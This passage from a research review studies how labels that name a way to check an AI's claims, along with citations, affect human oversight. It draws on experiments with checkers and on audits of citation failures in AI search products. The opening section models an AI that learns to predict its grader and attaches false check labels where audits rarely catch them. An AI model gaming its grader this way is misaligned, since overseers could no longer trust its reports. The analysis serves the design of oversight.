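A developer could respond by auditing some labels and punishing false ones. Suppose a false label earns 1 if nobody catches it, an honest "no check known" earns 0.5, and the audit catches 16% of false labels. (These figures are invented.) If a caught label costs the model a penalty P, the average reward for a false label is

0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × P.

Without a penalty, the expected reward for lying is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for honesty. The two are equal when 0.16 × P = 0.34, or P = 2.125, so honesty has the higher expected reward only if the penalty is more than about 2.1 times the reward for an undetected lie. The necessary penalty rises quickly as audits get weaker.

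| Share of false labels caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 9 |
| 16% | More than about 2.1 |
| 30% | More than about 0.7 |
| Above 50% | None |

The developer could instead raise the reward for "no check known" above 0.84, but then the model would have little reason to look for a real check.

A large penalty has its own cost, because audits also make mistakes. Suppose a label with a real, working check earns 1, but the audit wrongly calls it false 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 × P, which falls below 0.5 once the penalty passes 4. The developer would have to keep the penalty between 2.1 and 4. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of good labels, no penalty would work, since any penalty large enough to deter false labels would also make "no check known" the better choice for a claim with a good check. In general, the average reward for a good label exceeds that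 for a false one by

(c − f) × (1 + P),

where c is the share of false labels caught and f is the share of good labels wrongly flagged. If f is larger than c, increasing the penalty makes things worse. The judge in Naboulsi's study, which often called real citations fake, suggests that f won't be negligible.

The 16% is also an average over very different claims. The audit could be catching 90% of false labels on figures that take minutes to look up and 5% on everything else, if about one label in eight were on such a figure. With a penalty of 3, a false label on the ridership figure would then earn 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6, and one on the causal claim would earn 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. A model that had learned to predict its grader would therefore label the ridership figure honestly but lie in its label on the causal claim. To prevent that, the developer would need a penalty above 9 for causal claims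 and an audit that wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the good labels on them, or would have to pay for enough weeks of analysis to catch more of the false ones.

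## Studies of people checking labelled answers

Once training is over, overseers have to run the checks themselves, and labels are only worth having if they make that work cheaper. For a batch of claims, the cost of oversight is

cost = time reading labels + time running checks + (errors missed × harm per error),

with the harm converted into minutes of work. Someone who accepts every claim unread spends no time but misses every error. An experiment in which labels make people faster therefore proves little unless it also counts the errors they miss.

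If a check always catches the error, it is worth running when

chance of an error × harm of missing it > time the check takes.

Suppose a wrong ridership figure would take the council two hours to sort out later. A five-minute lookup is then worth doing if the chance of an error is above about 4%, or above about 1.7% if a label cuts the lookup to two minutes. Checking the causal claim might take an analyst three weeks, or 120 hours. With a 20% chance that the claim is wrong, the analysis is worth doing if missing the error would do more than 600 hours' worth of harm. At $100 an hour that is $60,000, which is very little next to a policy costing $30 million a year, so even a long check can easily be worth running if somebody can still act on the result.

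*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search that a person can stop at any time, and finds an error rate below which checking isn't worth the effort. Easier checking lowers that threshold, so fewer errors get through. But people who trust the AI model too much also check less and finish sooner, so shorter checking times could come from good labels or from misplaced trust.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) measures the burden differently, as the share of a tool's output that a person still has to inspect. The reviewer starts with the answers that have the lowest stated confidence, and can't sort them this way if the tool states none. A check label doesn't solve this problem, because it describes how to check a claim but not how likely the claim is to be wrong.

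### Full documents, passages and explanations

The most useful experiment for this comparison comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the United States to check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers prompted a model to write plausible errors, then edited them to match the style of the right answers.

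For help, a third of the participants could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the rest saw another model's explanation of why the answer was right.

| Help | Mean time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
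| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

The last two columns are a derivation from the accuracy and acceptance rates. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept and d the share of wrong answers that they reject. Then

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3d,

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d).

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

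d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6.

For the full article, that is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) ÷ 0.6, or about 74%.

The explanation group was much worse at catching errors than either of the other groups, and those differences were far too large to be chance, though the gap between 74% and 81% might be. Overall accuracy still didn't differ significantly between the groups, because the explanation group accepted nearly every right answer. People in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so those who had explanations apparently didn't notice that they were missing more errors.

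At these rates, checking 100 answers would take about 55 minutes with passages and 42 with explanations. The explanations save 13 minutes but let through 12 more errors, so they are the better choice only if each missed error does no more harm than losing about a minute. The passages also led people to reject about ten more right answers. If clearing each of those took another 46 seconds with the full article, the break-even point would rise to about 100 seconds per missed error, but few errors in a report to a city council would do so little harm.

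The recorded times cover only the answers that people judged correctly. Right answers that people accepted made up about 85% of those in the explanation group and 74% in the full-article group. If accepting a right answer is quicker than finding an error, the table overstates how much time the explanations save.

The explanations were also especially risky because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but had told participants that a different AI would check the answer. For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong anyway, and the researchers left those explanations in. People in this group couldn't open the article, so they had little chance of catching an error unless the explanation revealed it. The result shows what can happen when an argument for the answer replaces the evidence, but it doesn't mean that every explanation is harmful.

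### When a passage is enough

In the bus example, a label that shows the agency's row for 2025 is like the passages, and one that reads "the agency's tables confirm this" is like the explanations. The row is enough to check the ridership figure, but no short passage could settle the causal claim.

Irons and colleagues found a similar limit when they separated simple answers from lists and summaries. The kind of help people had made no detectable difference to their accuracy on simple answers. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. People with passages accepted fewer of the lists and summaries than people with the full article did, perhaps because they rejected whatever the passages didn't cover.

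Finding the right passage automatically is also difficult. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three older models to pick the sentences behind an answer, then asked a model the same question, giving it only those sentences. The model reached the same answer about half to three quarters of the time. When the chosen sentences don't lead to the same answer, a person checking it has to go back to the whole document. In a project on police records, journalists had been reading files of dozens of pages by hand. A keyword search cut their review time sevenfold, but it flagged many irrelevant passages and missed many relevant ones.

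Lin and colleagues' proposed solution, BLIP, searches for a small set of sentences from which the same model gives the same answer. This guarantees that the passage is enough to produce the answer, but a model that misreads a sentence may misread it again. The search also drops sentences that the answer doesn't need, which might include the most important line for a refuting check, such as the footnote saying that the agency changed how it counts passengers.

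### A verdict can mislead even beside the evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested what happens when people see both the evidence and a model's opinion of it. They built an AI fact-checker and compared it with paid raters on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%.

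Sending only those 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the evidence the AI had found. This worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. The researchers measured confidence by running the AI 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict, which is more work than asking a model how sure it is.

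They also tried nine kinds of help on the harder sentences. Showing people search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were with no help when it was wrong. People over-relied on the AI even though the quotations were on the same screen and they were warned that it could be mistaken.

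With practice, the same pool of raters had become much better at the task without help by a later round, and evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. Labels that help a new councillor might therefore not help an experienced auditor.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that people could open with a click in the same window. Some people also saw an explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the experiment, 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim and only three people never opened any. The explanations didn't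 increase over-reliance.

This doesn't really contradict the DeepMind result, because everyone in the experiment saw the AI's verdict, including the group without explanations. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of adding explanations to a verdict, but not the effect of the verdict itself. Participants could also choose "do more research", a safe alternative to accepting the AI's prediction. Warren and colleagues did find that people used the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed.

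### Sources that nobody opens

Most people don't look at evidence that is on another website. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Mean time when it was wrong |
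|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

(People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but this improvement took a lot of extra time. In a batch of 100 answers with 30 wrong, sources alone would add about 28 minutes, and people would catch three more errors and accept about four more right answers.

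Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people opened one, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't, and took about twice as long. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, but they still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in a similar way. People still agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. A check label might have helped by giving the calculation and the result that would refute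 the claim (anything below 66.7%). A computer could also run that check instead of a person.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), researchers built a question-answering website that attached zero, one or five citations to each answer. People said they trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were taken at random from other people's questions. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. The experiment measured stated trust, not whether people accepted false answers, but it suggests that a useless check label could make a claim more convincing to people who don't run the check.

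### Linking every number or claim

The experiments closest to the full proposal put links throughout an answer. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early one, which tested SymGen. SymGen has a model write a reference to a data field wherever it would otherwise write a number. Software then fills in the number, and a reader can hover over it to see which field it came from.

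Sixty people checked summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. Half the summaries had one number swapped for a similar one from the wrong field. When the numbers were linked to their table cells, people took 20% less time on average and were equally likely to spot errors. Unlike the CSIRO explanations, the links saved time only on finding the right cell. All the planted errors were wrong numbers, so the test didn't cover false wording around a correct number. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the links can't prevent such wording.

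*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) split both a chatbot's answers and the scientific papers behind them into separate claims. Readers could click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence in a paper. The interface also flagged evidence without a close match and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out. That list helps with answers that mislead by omission, which check labels have trouble catching.

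Twenty-six NASA researchers each did two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that showed source quotations. In each task, they questioned the chatbot about four papers on Mars exploration and edited a 300-word draft that a model had written. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but they kept about as much of the draft (0.75 compared with 0.73, where 1 means no edits). PaperTrail also had a lower usability score, 4.48 compared with 5.05.

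Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. Over half the participants mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This suggests that an overseer who doubts a claim may still accept it if running the check would mean missing a deadline.

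The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people fixed mistakes, because it counted edits, and a careful reader should leave a good draft alone. The claim-by-claim links were also on the chatbot's answers rather than the draft, so participants had to work out which sentences of the draft were in doubt. With 26 participants, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate change in editing.

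### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Developers can't run an experiment with people each time they change a model, so they would need an automatic measure of whether its labels help. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose one, called error verifiability, in *Justified or Just Convincing*. A rater judges whether an answer is right, first from the question and answer alone, then with the model's justification as well.

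| The answer is | Without the justification, the rater | A good justification would |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | Expose the error |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Not talk the rater out of rejecting it |
| Right | Rejects it | Show that it is right |
| Right | Accepts it | Not create false doubts |

For each row, let v be the share of cases that the rater judges correctly with the justification. The score is the average of the four:

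v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ 4.

If a model is right 90% of the time and the rater accepts everything, ordinary accuracy is 90%, but the rater's v_bal is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing. In the CSIRO experiment, a measure like this would have penalised the explanations for the errors that people missed, whereas overall accuracy barely did.

Training models to give better answers didn't reliably raise v_bal. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through post-training. Accuracy on school maths problems rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while v_bal changed little. In one of the models, training on preferences between answers made some errors harder to spot. Raters who had wrongly accepted an answer when they saw it on its own corrected themselves 72% of the time before the model had this training and 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the training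 made wrong answers sound more convincing.

Larger models didn't do better either. Among seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This may be partly because a strong model gets only the difficult questions wrong, where mistakes are harder to spot however the model explains them. Splitting the cases by the rater's first judgement only partly corrects for this. Whatever the cause, the missed errors are a problem for an overseer, who has to find whatever errors remain.

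Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style had mixed effects, and making the least confident ones sound less certain usually raised v_bal by less than 0.02. Adding outside information worked better. For maths, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out disagreements, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification and flagged any problems in the text, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

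Most of the raters were language models. Nineteen students judged 40 maths problems for comparison, and they agreed moderately with the models (kappa about 0.5). The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They saw ordinary maths solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the flags on factual claims would help people. The flags are verdicts from another model, and the DeepMind raters relied too much on verdicts.

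A check label only points to outside information, so better-written labels alone might do as little for error verifiability as better-written justifications did.

### Which features to keep in a label

A link to the exact passage or table cell is the best-supported feature. Passages cut checking time by 28% compared with the full document in the CSIRO experiment, and SymGen's links cut it by 20% compared with plain text. In both studies, people caught about as many errors with these aids as without them. For the ridership figure, the label should show the agency's row next to the claim, with the full table and its footnotes one click away. It shouldn't add "confirmed" just because the model judged the claim correct. If a developer wants to include the model's verdict, it would be safer to show it after the overseer has made a first judgement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which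 a similar rule reduced over-reliance.

No participant in these experiments saw a label stating which result would refute the claim, how long the check would take, or that a value judgement has no check. The experiments also don't show how much time people would spend reading a label on every claim, although complaints about PaperTrail's cluttered screen suggest it could be substantial. Reading a label on a trivial claim could easily take more time than the label saves.

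The tasks were also unlike the harder half of the bus answer. People could settle nearly every claim in a minute or two, so the results are weak evidence of whether a councillor would commission three weeks of analysis to carry out a check named in a label. Errors were also common, with 30% of the CSIRO answers and half of the answers in the Theta experiment wrong. If only 3% of claims were wrong, an overseer might see 50 good labels in a row and stop opening them.

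A better test would give people a fixed amount of time and more claims than they could check, so they had to choose which ones to check. Some would get answers without labels, some with labels naming real checks, and some with labels naming checks too weak to expose a false claim. If people with the weak labels caught fewer errors than people with no labels, the weak labels would be making oversight worse, even if everyone finished sooner.

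## Audits of citations in deployed systems

Citations are the only part of the proposal in wide use. Chatbots, research agents and Google's AI Overviews all attach links to their answers. AI Overviews are short answers that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month. Researchers audit these products from outside by asking questions, following the links and counting how often they fail.

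A citation can fail in three ways. In the bus answer, the link beside the ridership figure might lead to a page that never existed, it might lead to a real page that doesn't give the figure, or it might be missing. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang for the finding that such systems often cite inaccurately. Audits since 2023 have covered far more products, but each defines failure differently.

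### Links to pages that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems from 2025 gave in answer to 100 research questions. If a page didn't load, the paper's software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. The paper counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were hallucinated.

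The two research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The gap mostly reflects Google's agent, which hallucinated 13% of its links and produced nearly three quarters of the two agents' total. OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

Gaps in the archive can inflate the rates that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds. If the archive never saved a real page that later went offline, the link to that page counts as hallucinated.

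An audit of citations can be badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models couldn't be traced to anything. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected this figure in November. The original software had read the references from PDF files and garbled many of their identifiers. Working from the papers' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. An audit of chatbot answers could go wrong in the same way as this audit of scholarly papers. It could also miss fakes if it only tested whether links work, because two of the 13 carried a real paper's identifier and would have passed.

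Web search has made invented links much rarer. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that models without web search gave working links 40% to 70% of the time. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which covers both real users' conversations and laboratory runs, reports a hallucinated citation rate of 1–2%.

Rao and colleagues cut the rate of dead links further by giving models a small program that tests links as the models write. The rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the two other main models tested, although the program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, often proposed the same bad links again despite the program's warnings. Developers could run an executable check that each cited page exists before anyone sees the answer, but it is harder to check whether the page supports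 the claim.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest recent audit. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. A judge model, Grok 4.1, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages its Overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims |
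|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three rows, which add up to 11.0%, as unsupported. In one Overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the Overview's own source, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98.

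A reader could refute one of the contradicted claims by opening the source that contradicts it. The reader would have to check every cited page to discover that none of them mentions a claim, and the median Overview cites eight.

The real failure rate may be lower than 11%, because the software didn't read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the Overviews that cite them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts failed only because the cited page had changed before the software read it.

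Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited research agents and AI search engines in August 2025. They put 303 questions to nine systems, 168 from a website about public debates and 135 from experts in various fields. GPT-5 judged whether each listed source supported each statement. One of their measures is

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations.

If an audit measured only the share of citations that support their claims, an answer with one good citation and nine unsupported claims would score 100%. The auditors therefore also report the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

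| Research agent | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

(For Gemini's citation accuracy, the paper's text gives 40.3% instead.)

The Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% means three or four accurate citations per answer. But the judge considered only about seven statements per answer relevant, and 97.5% of those had no support. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be on statements the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately (0.62) with people's verdicts in a sample of 100. The large gap between GPT-5 and the other agents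 may well be real, but the exact rates are not very reliable, and all of these products have changed since.

Medical answers had similar problems. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions using SourceCheckup, a tool that compares each statement with the sources given for it. An earlier version of the tool agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

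For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, the sourcing problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so the 31% figure doesn't separate missing sources from bad ones. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since the EBU and BBC report asks for prominent links to original content.

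A page can exist and support the claim but still be a poor source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through four AI search engines, and a detection program classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated, though such programs make mistakes. If a model wrote a cited page, the page may contain the same error as the answer, and a reader who checked one against the other would find that they match.

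### Claims without a source

*Sources of Truth* (2026) audited 1,140 answers to mental health questions and found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of Google's AI Overviews and 0.3% of Perplexity's. Answers with some citations can still leave most claims uncited. In the DeepTRACE audit, Perplexity's research agent gave about one citation for every five statements, while GPT-5's gave seven citations for every five.

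A higher citation rate doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers. Of the six models in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, but was right 93.7% of the time, while GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and was right 85.0% of the time. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, but developers can't use citation rate as a measure of accuracy.

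A missing citation is also as ambiguous as a bare "none" label, since it could mean that the claim is a value judgement, that a search failed, or that no search was done.

### Why two audits of the same product disagree

Soon after Xu and colleagues began collecting AI Overviews, the company Oumi audited the same product for the *New York Times* and found three times their rate of unsupported claims. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the audit. Oumi offers tools for building judge models like the one it used, so it benefits from the publicity.

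| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions from a test called SimpleQA |
| Text compared with the claims | Full text of the cited pages | Only the passages that Google's links highlight |
| Claims per Overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Claims without support | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 42% | 39%, counting only correct answers |

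Suppose a highlighted sentence gives the ridership as 230,000 and the year appears only in the page's title. The claim "230,000 in 2025" could pass the first audit and fail the second. Webb's stricter rule better matches what readers see if they click and look only at the highlighted text, but it can count a claim as unsupported when the evidence is two lines above the highlight.

The two audits nearly agree on the share of answers that contain an unsupported claim. An Overview with 13 claims has many more chances to contain one than an Overview with three, which offsets the lower rate per claim. (If failures were independent, only about 22% of Xu and colleagues' Overviews would be fully supported, since 0.89¹³ is 0.22. The actual figure is 42%, so failures cluster in certain Overviews.) The SourceCheckup figure of 50% to 90% is also a rate per answer, so comparing it with Xu and colleagues'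 11% rate per claim doesn't show that medical chatbots are five to eight times worse.

Google told reporters that Oumi's audit had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. One objection was that people don't normally search for SimpleQA questions. This matters less for comparisons over time, because Oumi ran 158 of the same searches in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, but it suggests that citations don't automatically improve when answers do.

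### What an outside audit can't explain

The newer model may have answered more often from memory and added links afterwards, or Google may have changed how it picks the passages. Auditors can count the failures but can't tell which explanation is right. If the page cited for the bus figure doesn't contain it, the model might have misread a good page, the search might have returned only bad ones, or training might have rewarded the model for adding any link.

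To separate the first two explanations, auditors would need to see which pages the search returned. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) found no complete record of these pages in the data available from four AI search products. For ChatGPT, only 5 of the 604 links credited in answers appeared among the 1,481 search results in the data, so those results can't include everything the model was given.

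Rao and colleagues found archived copies of 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an out-of-date index. They found no archived copies of any dead links from four of OpenAI's search models, which is consistent with those models making up the addresses. They couldn't confirm either explanation without access to the systems.

Researchers who can see inside a system learn more. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which several agents pass text to one another, and traces each citation error to the agent that introduced it. In two systems built on stronger models, the main problem shifted from hallucination in some agents to faulty citations in the orchestrator, which coordinates the others. This result shows developers where to look, but not whether reward caused the errors.

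### How often people open citations

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's citations got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. The sample is tiny, but these students were told to assess accuracy, so people asking ordinary questions probably click less.

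*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses Pew Research Center records of ordinary browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers included only the first three links and collected the Overviews in April, when some may have cited different pages. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for readers to be checking a substantial share of claims.

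The Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 1.4 unsupported claims each. At that rate, people would see about 1,400 unsupported claims in a thousand visits and open a source on about ten of those visits. Even if those ten people found every unsupported claim on their page, about 99% would go unnoticed. Labels that relied on readers to run the checks would probably do little better, so it makes sense for software to run the quick ones, such as looking up the ridership figure, before the answer appears.
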